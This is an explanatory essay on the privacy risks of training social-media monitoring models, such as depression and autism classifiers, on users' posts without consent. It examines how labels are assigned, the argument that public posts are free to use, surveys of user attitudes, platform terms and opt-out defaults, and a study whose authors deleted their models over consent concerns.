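# Privacy risks of training monitoring models on social media posts without consent

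## How social media posts become monitoring systems

Social media monitoring means reading posts in bulk on platforms such as X, Reddit and Facebook to find particular content or people. A large platform carries far more text than any staff could read, so software does most of the reading. The simplest tools search for keywords. More capable ones use a monitoring model, which is a language model or text classifier that takes in a post and returns a score or a flag, such as "probable depression" or "possible threat". Developers train these models on examples, often posts that researchers or companies copied without asking the people who wrote them. Goswami, Naveen Kumar and Das (2026), in *NLP Privacy Risk Identification in Social Media (NLP-PRISM)*, reviewed 203 papers on the analysis of social media text and found that only 19 highlighted privacy in how the data was compiled.

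Health researchers are among the heaviest users of social media posts. *Harnessing Facebook to Investigate Real-World Mentions of Adverse Events* collected 64,202 Facebook posts from 2022 to 2024 and searched them for side effects of semaglutide and other new weight-loss drugs. Platforms also sort posts to help moderators find hate speech or, on support forums, people in danger. *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums* (Yates, Cohan and Goharian, 2017) trained a model on posts from ReachOut, an Australian forum for young people, to grade each post on a four-level scale from "green" (no action needed) to "crisis".

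Police departments buy monitoring as a service. The Intercept (2025) obtained emails in which Dataminr, a company with access to every post on X, alerted the Los Angeles police to more than 50 protests between October 2023 and April 2024. The company also forwarded angry tweets by Taylor Swift fans about Ticketmaster, under the heading "L.A. Threats and Disruptions". Immigration agencies read the accounts of asylum seekers and visa applicants, according to *Social Media Monitoring*, a guide by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. The US State Department said in 2025 that it would use AI on the accounts of student-visa holders, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026). American middle and high schools pay companies to monitor what pupils write, a business that began with the aim of supporting mental health and preventing shootings, according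 to UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7*. An employer could run similar software on job applicants' public accounts to look for insults or talk of drugs, for example.

### One post, step by step

Suppose a Reddit user writes under a pseudonym in a general chat forum: "Week three on the new tablets and still wide awake at four every morning." The post doesn't name an illness or a medicine.

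Researchers can collect a user's posts in two ways. They may search the site for one post and then fetch the rest of the account's history. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) used Brandwatch, a commercial search tool, to search all of Reddit for posts from 2024 that combined a phrase such as "my psychiatrist said I have" with a mental health term. The search found 83,140 candidate authors, and the study then drew on their posting histories. Researchers may instead download everything on the site. *Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media* (2025) used all available Reddit data from 2005 to 2023, downloaded from an archive maintained by the Pushshift project. In either case, the user gets no notice, and deleting a post does not remove copies that have already been downloaded.

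The next stage is cleaning the data. In *MindSET*, Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues (2025) describe how they cleaned a Reddit dataset of more than 13 million labelled posts. They removed text in other languages, duplicates and sexual content, and replaced usernames and post numbers with random integers. They did not scan the posts themselves for identifying details because the dataset was too large for the computing power they had, so if a user had named a town or a clinic, the name would have stayed in. They also acknowledge that the users may not have consented to research on their posts.

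Labelling gives each post or account the answer that the model will later have to predict. If this user wrote "I was diagnosed with depression" in another forum a year earlier, the account goes into the depression group, along with the post about the tablets.

Mankarious and colleagues then fine-tuned two modestly sized language models on their labelled posts. RoBERTa, a general model, read all of a user's posts joined into a single document, while MentalRoBERTa, a related model built for mental health research, read them one at a time. With whole histories, RoBERTa did better at telling depression from no depression. It caught 87% of the users with a diagnosis, and 79% of the users it flagged had one. The test set held equal numbers of diagnosed and undiagnosed users, so these figures imply that the model wrongly flags about 23 in every 100 undiagnosed users. On a platform where one user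 in twenty has a depression diagnosis, the same error rates would give about five wrong flags for every right one.

Once trained, the model scores posts that were not in its training data. These posts may come from the same forum, or from other people on another platform years later.

The invented post can enter a model at three points. The first is pre-training, when a developer trains a model on a large, general collection of text, much of it from the web, so that it learns how language works. Goswami and colleagues note that developers often assemble these collections with little transparency, so the user has no good way to find out whether the post is in one. The second is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a single task, like the depression labels above. Here a determined user could at least find out which datasets exist. The third is live reading, when the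 model takes the post as input and returns a score. The model doesn't learn from the post at this stage, but whoever runs the system can store the post and the score and train on both later.

### Where the label "depressed" comes from

The mental health labels in training data rarely come from examining the person. In *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, Di Cara, Maggio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 studies that tried to predict mental health from tweets and compared the 119 datasets behind them. Only 16 of the datasets relied on anything outside the tweets, such as a questionnaire the person had completed. The labels came from keywords in 51 datasets and from self-disclosure in 29. The creators of another 14 did not explain clearly how they had assigned the labels.

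Some keyword rules are much more careful than others. Under one rule that Di Cara and colleagues cite, users counted as depressed if they wrote "depress" more than five times in two weeks, and a clinical psychologist then read each user's timeline to check whether the label was reasonable. Another rule required only a single tweet containing "depression", and nobody checked the label.

Self-disclosure seems stricter, since the user has to say something like "I was diagnosed with depression", but the software that looks for such sentences only matches strings. The search phrases in *Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media* include "my depression", which also appears in "my depression essay is due on Friday". Yates and colleagues built a widely used Reddit dataset of 9,210 users with a self-reported diagnosis and 107,274 without. Three lay readers checked every match to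 exclude hypotheticals, denials and quotations of other people, and a user was kept only if at least two readers agreed. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* shows how much such checking matters. Its team had 12,724 candidate posts after filtering by activity, but only 4,679, a little over a third, after requiring writers to attribute the condition explicitly to themselves.

Forum membership is the loosest of these signals. For *An Annotated Dataset for Explainable Interpersonal Risk Factors of Mental Disturbance* (2023), researchers gathered 3,362 posts from the Reddit forums r/depression and r/SuicideWatch in about a month. They then removed by hand any posts that were empty, irrelevant, or about someone other than the writer. Without this last check, the dataset would treat a woman asking for advice about her sibling as a patient.

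Even a sincere disclosure is weak evidence. Owen, Lynham and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* that researchers cannot verify self-reported diagnoses. Di Cara and colleagues cite a schizophrenia experiment in which models trained on such diagnoses did fairly well on their own data but poorly on people diagnosed by clinicians. The labels can also go out of date. *Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders* (2026) uses Reddit posts written between 2006 and 2017, so someone who mentioned a depression diagnosis in 2009 is still in the depression group, whatever has happened since.

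These datasets pose an odd privacy problem because their makers remove the posts that are most openly about mental health. A model trained on posts full of the word "depression" would learn to spot the word and little else, so Yates and colleagues, and later Mankarious and colleagues, deleted posts from mental health forums and posts containing mental health terms. They kept everything else each person wrote, and all of it now carries a health label. In the Mankarious dataset, the 6,530 users in the depression group have about 236 texts each. Someone may have disclosed a diagnosis in one sentence on one forum, perhaps to comfort a stranger, and the dataset then treats a couple of hundred of their remarks on other subjects as samples of how a depressed person writes. A post about the person's tablets would probably be kept too, if it used none of the obvious terms.

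The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified by reasonably likely means. Posts from an account under a pseudonym are therefore personal data if a determined reader could identify the owner from the town, job and dates they mention. Replacing the username with a number does not remove those details. The law gives stricter protection to special category data, which include information about health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. A post that says "Still awake at four" hardly looks like health data, but it comes much closer once a dataset labels it "depression". The controller is the body that decides why and how to process the data and is legally responsible for it. One post can have several controllers in turn, such as the university that built the dataset,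 the company that trained a model on it and the agency that runs the model.

### A trained classifier or a prompted model

The process described so far involves building a classifier for the purpose, which takes thousands of labelled posts. Since about 2023, operators have also been able to paste a post into a general language model and ask a question about it in plain English. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the model gets no worked examples of the task.

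*Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (Gulino and Petrucci, 2026) describes a system that scores Reddit comments using a language model, a prompt a few lines long and a formula. The model reads a comment and picks which of eight emotions apply. The formula then adds three points for suicide intent, two each for hopelessness and worthlessness, and one each for sadness, loneliness, anger, emptiness and cognitive dysfunction. Two to four points mean "mild depression", and seven or more mean "severe depression (high alert)". If the model found sadness and hopelessness in the post about the tablets, the user would get three points and be labelled with "mild depression". If it found only tiredness, the user would get no points.

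Gulino and Petrucci tested nine general models on about a fifth of a set of some 6,000 posts that people had already labeled for these emotions. They measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds. The best general model, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's freely downloadable Gemma 3, scored 0.75. The best classifier trained on the other posts in the set scored 0.80. Gulino and Petrucci then used their own hardware to run Gemma on 469,692 posts they had scraped from four mental health forums. One was r/depression_partners, where, judging by its name, many of the writers are describing someone else's illness.

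General models do less well on some tasks. *ReDepress* (2025), a study of relapse into depression, tested whether they could recognise habits of thought, such as a tendency to interpret events negatively. Accuracy ranged from 0.72 on the easiest of these to 0.41 on the hardest, and the models did worse throughout than ones trained on labelled posts. The models dated from 2024 and had about 70 billion parameters, so the gap may well be smaller now. Prompting is still good enough for researchers to use at scale. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) ran 1.28 million tweets through a quick general-purpose filter, then used a language model to look for symptoms of depression in the 215,540 that passed. The people who wrote the tweets had disclosed ADHD or autism, but the model was looking for depression.

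When a monitoring system prompts an existing language model instead of training a classifier, the question of consent moves to the model's pre-training. The maker of a classifier has a list of the posts it learned from, and a person could in principle ask to be removed from it. The operator of a prompted model has no such list. The model learned how unhappy people write mainly in pre-training, from text that its developer gathered for general purposes, quite possibly including forums where people discussed their depression. The operator can truthfully say that nobody's posts were used to train a depression detector, but the detector relies on posts that another company used earlier, and the people who wrote them are harder to find and ask. Prompting also does not remove the need for labelled data, since Gulino and Petrucci needed human-labelled posts to find out whether their method worked.

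### Authors and monitored persons

An author is someone whose post ended up in a training set, and a monitored person is someone whose posts a finished model scores. The user with the tablets could be both. But the two groups may hardly overlap if someone trains a model on Reddit posts from the 2010s and runs it on X today. The undiagnosed users whom researchers include for comparison are also authors, although no one thinks of them as having disclosed anything.

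People whose posts train a monitoring model have reason to ask whether they agreed to that use, whether anyone could recover their words or identity from the model, and how they could withdraw. The people being monitored may not have posts in any dataset. Their concerns are whether the score is right, what else the operator can infer about them, and whether a counsellor, the police or someone else acts on it.

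Consent from the people whose posts train a model does not cover the people it monitors, and consent from the people monitored does not cover those whose posts were used. A research team could train a model entirely on posts from consenting volunteers, and a police department could then run it on people who had agreed to nothing. Yates and colleagues suggest monitoring how a patient responds to treatment. A clinic could do that with the patient's full consent, using a model trained on posts by thousands of Reddit users who had never heard of the model.

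## Whether a public post is free to use

Researchers who collect posts without asking often defend the practice by pointing out that the posts were already public. Spelled out, the defence has four premises:

1. Anyone can see the post.
2. The author knew that when posting it.
3. If people knowingly put something where anyone can see it, anyone may read it.
4. Copying posts in bulk and training a model on them are only more reading.

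It follows that nobody needs the author's permission to do either.

### The case for it

People quote letters printed in newspapers and count words in old pamphlets without asking permission. A rule that required permission would let people block the study of what they had said in public, and a harasser with a large following could use it to avoid scrutiny. People who posted publicly could have used a locked account or a private group instead. Training is also impersonal, since no human has to read any particular post and one post among millions barely changes the resulting model. Someone who spent years on r/depression would also learn how depressed people write, and few would say that this person had wronged the forum's members. Many people who posted under pseudonyms a decade ago are impossible to reach, so a strict rule would end a good deal of research, some of it meant to help people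 like them.

The sociologist Jason Kaufman led a project that downloaded the Facebook profiles of an entire year of students at an unnamed American university. *But the data is already public* (Zimmer, 2010) quotes him defending the project by asking whether someone taking notes in a public square would need consent from everyone there.

Other researchers go further and treat posting as a form of consent. For *What can we learn about the psychiatric diagnostic categories*, Ghosh, McVicar and colleagues (2022) scraped 10,933 personal accounts of mental illness from LiveJournal, a blogging site with communities for people with particular diagnoses. They used software to group symptoms that tended to appear together, but didn't train a language model. A university ethics committee approved the work, and the researchers wrote that they could not obtain direct consent, but that "implicit consent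 was deemed to have been given" because people had posted in an open forum.

The claim that posting publicly expresses consent is stronger than the four-premise argument, which holds only that permission is unnecessary. People consent to something in particular. Ghosh and colleagues say that members of these communities posted in the hope of support or advice, so it is hard to see how posting could express agreement to a study they had never heard of. Researchers who think such a study is justified would do better to argue that it needs no consent.

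### What the author could know

Some posts that researchers treat as public are not visible to everyone. Facebook let students restrict their profiles to others at the same university. Kaufman's team employed research assistants from inside that university, so the assistants may well have copied profiles that an outsider could not open. They could view the profiles of 1,446 of the 1,640 students in the class. According to the project's codebook, a profile was "public" or "private" only from the viewpoint of the assistant who downloaded it. Kaufman nonetheless argued that the team had collected only what was available on Facebook. A fairer test is whether a stranger with no membership or invitation could have read the page. Tweets from open accounts and posts on open Reddit forums pass this test.

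Users only partly understand what they have agreed to. *Towards an Ethical Framework for Publishing Twitter Data in Social Research* (Williams, Burnap and Sloan, 2017) reports a survey of British Twitter users in which about three-quarters knew that accepting Twitter's terms meant agreeing to share information with third parties. But in a July 2016 survey of 268 people with public Twitter accounts, nearly all of them in the United States, 61% had not known that academics ever used tweets. In the same survey, 43% believed that academics needed permission to use them, although Twitter's terms allowed it without permission.

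Mikal, Hurst and Conway (2016) held five two-hour focus groups with 26 Twitter users for *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring*. Participants knew that Twitter was public, but several assumed that deleting a tweet got rid of it, that old tweets were out of reach because the site would not scroll back that far, or that having few followers meant having few readers. Many did not know that software could search everyone's tweets for particular words or patterns.

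Defenders of training on public posts can reply that people who write to a newspaper cannot foresee every use of their letter either, and that knowing strangers can read it is enough. That seems right for reading, but the argument is weaker when the same limited knowledge has to justify copying, labelling and training.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that fits the setting it came from. Each setting has norms about which information is appropriate there and where it may go next. In an example from Zimmer's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005), patients normally discuss their bodies with a doctor but not their salaries. The doctor may pass a patient's symptoms to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer.

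Checking a flow of information against these norms means asking who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. The user who wrote in a general chat forum about new tablets and waking at four was telling other members about a bad week, and the usual terms are that people sympathise and scroll on. If a research team adds the post to a depression dataset, the words and their author stay the same, but the post now goes to the team and to everyone who later obtains the data, a remark about sleep becomes evidence of illness, and the team can keep it indefinitely. On Nissenbaum's account, this breaches the norms of the forum even though any stranger could have read the post. Nissenbaum applies the same reasoning to surveillance in public places, described in the 2004 article as unjust and even tyrannical.

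One difficulty is that online settings often lack agreed norms. In the 2016 American survey, one user wrote that anything posted publicly on Twitter was there for anyone to read, while others regarded their tweets as property that researchers were taking. The theory also seems to count against any new practice, including useful ones such as tracking flu through tweets. Nissenbaum answers that existing norms should be presumed right, but a new practice can override them if it better serves the values at stake. The purpose therefore matters, and using a tweet to map flu could be judged differently from using the same tweet for a police watchlist.

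Contextual integrity also leaves a lot to judgement, so two people could accept the theory and disagree about most datasets. This may be partly why so few people object to it. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critical article, reports that none of the scientists who discuss the theory disagree with it, although their understanding of it varied.

### Is training only more reading?

Zimmer thinks the comparison with a public square is inaccurate. An observer in a square sees whoever walks past, has to choose whom to watch, and learns little beyond what is visible. Kaufman's team got a list of names from the university and planned to collect data on the whole class every year for four years. They recorded students' home states, political views, sexual interests, friends and tastes, and added housing records from the university.

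Some public facts are so scattered, or so tedious to gather, that hardly anyone collects them. The law calls the protection this gives practical obscurity. The US Supreme Court used the phrase in 1989, when it ruled that the FBI could withhold a compiled criminal record even though police stations and courthouses held the individual entries as public records. Putting such records online changes who can realistically read them, which *Privacy in Context* (Radics, 2009) describes as a change from local to global access.

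Most old public posts, such as a remark deep in a 2011 thread, are private in practice because nobody is going to look for them. Scraping removes this protection by collecting the posts for everyone who later gets a copy. King and Saade (2026) make this point about training large general models in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, arguing that the scale of collection is itself a risk, even if every item was public. Pseudonyms also depend on obscurity, and recent experiments have made it much easier to identify the people behind them.

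The best reply available to a defender is that search engines ended obscurity long ago and that people have got used to it, but this works better for general pre-training collections than for depression datasets. A search engine leads the reader to the post in its original thread, and the link stops working once the author deletes the post. A depression dataset keeps one person's posts together under a diagnosis, even after the originals have gone. In a general pre-training collection, a post is one of billions, and nobody sorts the text by author or labels the people who wrote it. So the claim that "training is only reading" is more plausible for these collections than for datasets that organise text around individuals to teach a model to recognise a kind of person.

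This dispute rests on a disagreement about what privacy is for. When critics warned that outsiders could identify the students in the Facebook data, Kaufman asked what hackers would want to do with it. Zimmer points out that Kaufman was assuming people lose privacy only when someone harms them. On that view, a well-secured dataset without names wrongs nobody. The alternative view is that moving people's information out of the setting they chose and into a database is an affront to their dignity, even if nothing else happens. Kaufman's case also shows why relying on security is risky. Zimmer worked out within days that the university was Harvard, without opening the data, from the published codebook and the team's public remarks.

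The fact that a post is already public justifies reading it, and perhaps counting its words along with those of millions of others. Compiling and labelling a person's posts needs a further justification, though that doesn't necessarily mean asking everyone who posted.

### What users say

If privacy depends on the norms of a setting, its users' expectations are evidence about those norms. Most of this evidence concerns Twitter and academic research.

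Many of the 26 people in Mikal and colleagues' focus groups, 16 of whom reported a diagnosis of depression, agreed with the defenders that tweeting from an open account implied consent to analysis. Some described it as something they accepted in exchange for a free service. But they accepted it only if the data were anonymous and the results described groups. Software that could pick out individuals who seemed depressed made people uneasy because of the stigma, and they doubted it would work, since some of them go quiet when they feel low. They were more open to a therapist following a patient's mood through tweets, provided the patient agreed. The groups were small, and the researchers recruited mainly through a city forum on Reddit, so the participants were mostly young and male.

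The 2016 American survey measured responses to some of these conditions. Its 268 respondents imagined that a study had used one of their tweets, and then that particular facts about the study were true. Those who were neither comfortable nor uncomfortable make up the rest of each row.

| Circumstance | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| A computer program analysed the tweet and no researcher read it | 17% | 53% |
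| Researchers analysed it with millions of others | 21% | 53% |
| No further details given | 27% | 49% |
| Researchers read the tweet themselves | 37% | 38% |
| Researchers analysed it with only a few dozen others | 47% | 29% |
| Researchers used the person's entire Twitter history | 49% | 33% |
| Researchers also analysed profile details such as location | 55% | 24% |
| The person had since deleted the tweet | 64% | 16% |
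| Nobody told the person | 67% | 17% |

People minded their posts being read by machines less than by humans, which gives some support to the view that training is harmless. But they were much less comfortable when their whole posting history was used or when nobody told them about the use, and both are true of the mental health datasets built from Reddit.

The figures also depend heavily on wording. Before asking any of these questions, the researchers told respondents that people whose tweets appear in studies usually never find out. So the 27% who were uncomfortable with an unspecified study and the 67% who were uncomfortable with not being told were largely reacting to the same practice. It seems many people hadn't thought about not being told until they were asked about it.

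In a survey of paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, 65% said researchers should not be able to use tweets without permission. But 53% said they would agree if a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, and only 14% would refuse. So most of the objection was to not being asked. These workers may be more relaxed about research than most people.

Who uses the posts matters at least as much as how they use them. Williams and colleagues recruited 564 British Twitter users through social networks, so the sample isn't representative, and about 365 of them answered the questions on concern. For university research, 84% were not at all or only slightly concerned, though 80% expected researchers to ask before publishing one of their posts. For research by government departments, 49% were quite or very concerned, and for commercial research the figure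 was 51%. In the statistical model, heterosexual respondents had about half the odds of expressing a higher level of concern about government research, though the sample included only about 70 people who were not heterosexual.

One participant in Mikal and colleagues' groups said that researchers should have free access, advertisers should pay, and the government should have no access. *Attitudes towards the ethics of research using social media* (Golder, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 17 earlier studies and likewise found that people's views depended on the benefit of the research, who was doing it and whether the methods were sound. Citing the 84% to defend a model that a company trains and sells to the police would therefore be a mistake.

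Survey respondents object most strongly when asked about AI companies. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compares the answers of 76 people who work on AI, in universities and industry, with those of 212 members of the public, collected in 2025 and mostly in Europe. The survey asked whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data, such as social media posts, without "explicit informed consent". Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of the practitioners. Loakman and Lin discuss these results as views about the consent of copyright holders, which is narrower than the question they asked. This difference is small for posts, because the person who writes a post normally owns the copyright in it, but it would matter more to someone who is concerned about what a model could reveal and not about copyright.

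### Hard cases

A support forum is open so that someone who has just had a diagnosis can find it without an invitation, and silent readers are welcome because many of them are ill too. This openness is meant for other patients, so it is weak evidence that members would accept outside researchers. Ghosh and colleagues kept only the symptom words from each LiveJournal account and separated the text from usernames, which is much less intrusive than training on the full stories. Their study may well be defensible for that reason, and more so than an insurer's use of the same data would be.

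A throwaway account is one that a person creates for a single post, perhaps to describe an affair or an abusive parent, and then abandons. Keeping the post separate from the rest of their life is fairly good evidence that the author didn't want anyone to study it alongside other information about them, so the post isn't necessarily safe to collect just because the account has no other history. Collectors would also find it nearly impossible to ask the author for consent, and an offer to remove the post on request would probably never reach them. Collectors can at least avoid linking these posts to any other account.

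The argument that a public post is free to use fits a politician's post almost perfectly. A candidate who writes about immigration is addressing everyone, and voters have an interest in seeing the post archived and analyzed, even in ways the candidate would dislike. The EU legal phrase "manifestly made public" suits such posts well. But the replies come mostly from private citizens, and a dataset that collects them to train a classifier of political views records the opinions of people who may have thought they were arguing with one person.

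Deleting a post is the clearest sign that its author has changed their mind. One woman in Mikal and colleagues' groups occasionally deleted things she had posted when she was very young. Twitter's developer rules prohibited the use of deleted tweets at the time of the American survey. A politician's deleted promise is an exception, because the public has a reason to remember it. In other cases, a collector who keeps deleted posts is relying on permission that the author has withdrawn, if the author ever gave it.

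Some public posts disclose information about someone other than the poster, such as "my flatmate has stopped taking her lithium and I don't know what to do". The flatmate may not know that the post exists. None of the reasons for treating public posts as free to use apply to her, because she did not choose an open forum, accept any terms or decide against a locked account. The poster was probably within the norms of a support forum, where people ask for advice about those they live with. But a model developer who stores the post has information about the flatmate's health that she did nothing to make public.

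King and Saade describe how researchers at the University of Washington built MegaFace, a collection of more than 4 million images of faces for training facial recognition, partly from old pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. In 2019 *New York Times* reporters traced pictures of young children in MegaFace to the people who had posted them, many of whom were the children's parents. None of these people knew about the database. Some of the children, by then teenagers or older, resented the use of their faces.

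Text datasets contain many people who are described in somebody else's posts. The forum for partners of depressed people that Gulino and Petrucci scraped must contain many of them. Dataset makers who remove posts about somebody else do it to keep their labels accurate, but the same filter would protect third parties if developers applied it to everything they stored. Asking the author for consent would not protect them, because someone who posts about a flatmate's lithium cannot consent on the flatmate's behalf.

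## What counts as consent to training

Someone who trains a monitoring model on social media posts may claim that users gave permission by accepting the platform's terms, leaving a setting switched on, or saying nothing when the platform announced a change. Whether any of these counts as consent depends on what consent requires.

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes. The person must give it by a statement or a clear affirmative act, and can later withdraw it. The idea comes from medicine and research on human subjects, where the conditions are much the same.

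Consent is freely given if the person can refuse without losing something they need. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) explains that the European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national regulators, presumes consent is not free when a company requires it for a service that could run without the data. If a support forum required people to agree to training before they could read replies about their new diagnosis, a frightened newcomer would find it very hard to refuse.

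Consent is specific if it covers a stated purpose, and the European Data Protection Board asks for a separate opt-in for each purpose. Someone who lets a study of insomnia use their posts has not agreed to let the same posts train a depression detector. Permission "to develop AI" is too broad to count because it would cover both a translation app and a police watchlist.

For consent to be informed, people must at least know who controls the data, why it is being used, what kinds of data are involved, that they can withdraw and, where relevant, whether the data will be used to make automated decisions. Solove objects that a person could know all of this and still have no idea how likely the processing is to harm them. Someone whose posts are used for training might also want to know whose posts the finished model will score.

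Consent is unambiguous if the person does something that plainly means yes, such as ticking an empty box. Scrolling past a notice doesn't count. A public statement can also be clear without being consent. People who add #ActuallyAutistic to a tweet are telling readers that they are autistic, but nobody has asked them whether the tweet can be used to train a model, and the hashtag doesn't give that permission.

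A short message would be enough to ask the Reddit user who wrote about the new tablets for consent. It could explain that a named university wants to use the user's comments from the past five years to train a model that flags depression, that two clinics will run the model on patients who agree to it, and that nobody else will receive the comments. The user could ignore the message without consequence, or agree and later withdraw before a given date.

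### Accepting the terms of service

Everyone who opens an account accepts the platform's terms, but few people read them. In *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms*, Kang and McCosker (2026) assessed the terms of 13 platforms, collected between May and December 2025. Reddit's terms are 7,395 words long and would take an average adult about half an hour to read. All 13 documents scored above 13, roughly university level, on SMOG, a standard formula that uses the number of long words to estimate how much schooling a reader needs.

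Kang and McCosker also searched for 30 vague terms, such as "may", "certain" and "third parties". These made up 2.9% of the words in Pinterest's terms and 7.2% in LinkedIn's. The measure is crude, since "may" is often harmless and the list includes "personal information". Their finding that only WhatsApp's terms gave explicit periods for keeping data is more useful, but they did not read the platforms' separate privacy policies, where companies often put such details.

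None of the 13 documents Kang and McCosker examined commits the platform to offering separate choices for different uses of data. Under these terms, users accept every use at once, and they refuse by not joining or by closing their account. The study did not cover the screens users see, so some platforms may offer more choice in practice, as X and Meta do.

Accepting a platform's terms of service is not consent to a monitoring model in the GDPR's sense, even for a user who read every word. Refusing means leaving the place where their friends or fellow patients are, and one click covers every purpose. Terms that a user accepted in 2012 could not have informed them about a classifier that a researcher thought of in 2023. The user also made the agreement with Reddit, not with the university team that later copies the posts. Reddit may allow the copying, but that does not mean the user has agreed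 to it.

The law often holds people to contracts they haven't read, but some American courts have become stricter about contracts made online. *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (Elvy, 2024) cites *Sgouros v. TransUnion*, in which a federal appeals court would not presume that someone who clicks a box has notice of terms that they would have to scroll or follow a link to see. Other courts have held that general notice of a contract is not assent to every provision in it. A training clause several links deep might therefore not bind users even under contract law, which has an easier test for consent than the GDPR.

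### Settings that are on by default

X and its sister company xAI train the chatbot Grok on public posts unless the user objects. To object, according to X's help page, the user opens the settings, goes to "Privacy & Safety", "Data sharing and personalization" and then "Grok & Third-party Collaborators", and unticks the box that allows training. Engadget's *Here's how to stop Grok's AI models using your tweets for training* reports that X had posted instructions by May 2024 without making it clear that it was opting everyone in. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reports that the default still applied to American users in June 2026.

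What a default setting permits can change without any action by the user. Fortune (2024) reported that from 15 November 2024 X's policy would also let outside "collaborators" train models on user data. People who had been content to let Grok learn from their posts now had to object or accept training by companies they might not know.

X's opt-out also covers only training. Grok can still search public posts when it answers a question, and the only way X offers to keep posts out of those answers is to make the account private. Opting out gives users some protection as authors but none from monitoring, because anyone can still ask Grok what a user with a public account has been posting.

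Meta began training AI on the public posts of adult Europeans on 27 May 2025, including comments, photos and captions from past years. The Hamburg Data Protection Authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explains how to object. Users fill in a form for Facebook or Instagram, where giving a reason is optional, and get a confirmation in the app or by email. They must also be logged in and give an email address, according to The Star's *Last chance to stop Instagram training Meta's AI with your data* (2025). Anyone with several accounts has to object for each one, unless the accounts are linked. People without an account can object to Meta's use of data from elsewhere on the internet, but they have to provide more detail and supporting documents.

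The objection doesn't cover posts about the user on other people's accounts. The flatmate whose lithium someone else wrote about could fill in every form without keeping that post out of training. Regulators have begun to act on a related problem. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* reports that in November 2026 X suspended training on information about other people gathered by its AI agent, Grok Bot, after a request from Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

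Meta has since changed its rules again. Under its October 2026 terms, people in the EU and the UK could still object to certain uses "for now" (Cole, 2026, *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*). Norway's data protection authority warned that users could opt out but that it was almost impossible to be sure (Digi.no, 2026, *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder*).

Iceland's data protection authority told users that Meta would assume they had agreed if they did nothing, according to Island.is's *Meta plans to use Facebook and Instagram data to train artificial intelligence* (2025). Meta's legal argument relies on legitimate interests, a GDPR ground for processing data without consent. An opt-out lets people object to something the company has already decided to do.

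### What silence means

Someone who hasn't opted out may be happy with the training or not care, but they may also have given up halfway through the form, stopped using the account years ago, or never heard of the plan. The company sees the same missing opt-out in every case, and Solove says of inaction that "it signifies nothing".

The privacy group noyb (2025) commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training, and 27% had not heard of the plan. 40% of Instagram users remembered the notice in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. noyb is campaigning against Meta over the plan, and the 93% who did not say they wanted the training must include many who don't mind it. But the 27% who had not heard of the plan cannot have consented to it by staying silent.

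The best defence of opt-outs is that they let people who feel strongly refuse without bothering everyone else. Solove accepts them where the risk is low. This seems reasonable for a spelling checker, provided the company tells people and the form is easy to find. The defence is weak for depression detectors, where the risk is higher and the people with most reason to object may be too ill to look for the form. Research teams that scrape posts rarely offer any opt-out, so silence from the people who wrote those posts is even weaker evidence of consent.

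### The #ActuallyAutistic study

Autistic people use the hashtag #ActuallyAutistic to show that they are speaking for themselves. In 2024 Aditi Jaiswal and Peter Washington published a study that used the hashtag to train models to recognise autistic people by their tweets. The researchers hoped to offer cheap screening to communities with little access to diagnosis.

The researchers searched for English-language tweets posted with the hashtag from the start of 2014 to the end of 2022. They picked out the users whose profiles contained words such as "autistic" or "neurodiverse" and collected everything on their timelines. For comparison, they took 1,000 tweets a day without the hashtag over the same period, which brought the total to 6,515,470 tweets. They encrypted the user IDs and removed details such as email addresses, but did not ask the people who wrote the tweets for consent.

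One model classified single tweets with 73% accuracy. Another classified whole profiles and reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.78. This means that if someone picks one user at random from the autism group and one from the comparison group, there is a 78% chance that the model gives the user from the autism group the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

The models learned to predict who used the hashtag, which the researchers describe as an imperfect proxy for self-reported autism. An autistic person who never tweeted about it could easily have been in the comparison group.

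In July 2024, researchers who had trained models to predict autism from tweets revised their paper and, with three colleagues, explained why in Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024), *Addendum*. They had not obtained explicit consent, so they had deleted the tweets and the models, neither of which they had shared. They warned that insurers could use such models to profile people, universities and employers could use them to screen applicants, and governments could use them to watch citizens. They also asked other researchers to pause before doing more work on predicting autism from social media, and suggested surveying autistic people about whether such tools would be useful.

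Few research teams go this far, but even after the deletion, the paper is still available as a case study of what is possible, and anyone who can get the tweets could repeat the work. The team does not mention telling the people whose tweets it used, so most of them probably don't know that the models existed.

### A community's consent and a person's consent

Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of consent in *Ethics of the Use of Social Media as Training Data*, a commentary published with the addendum. One is consent to build the model at all, which researchers can seek in design sessions with the community the model is meant to serve. The other is each person's consent to the use of their own data in training.

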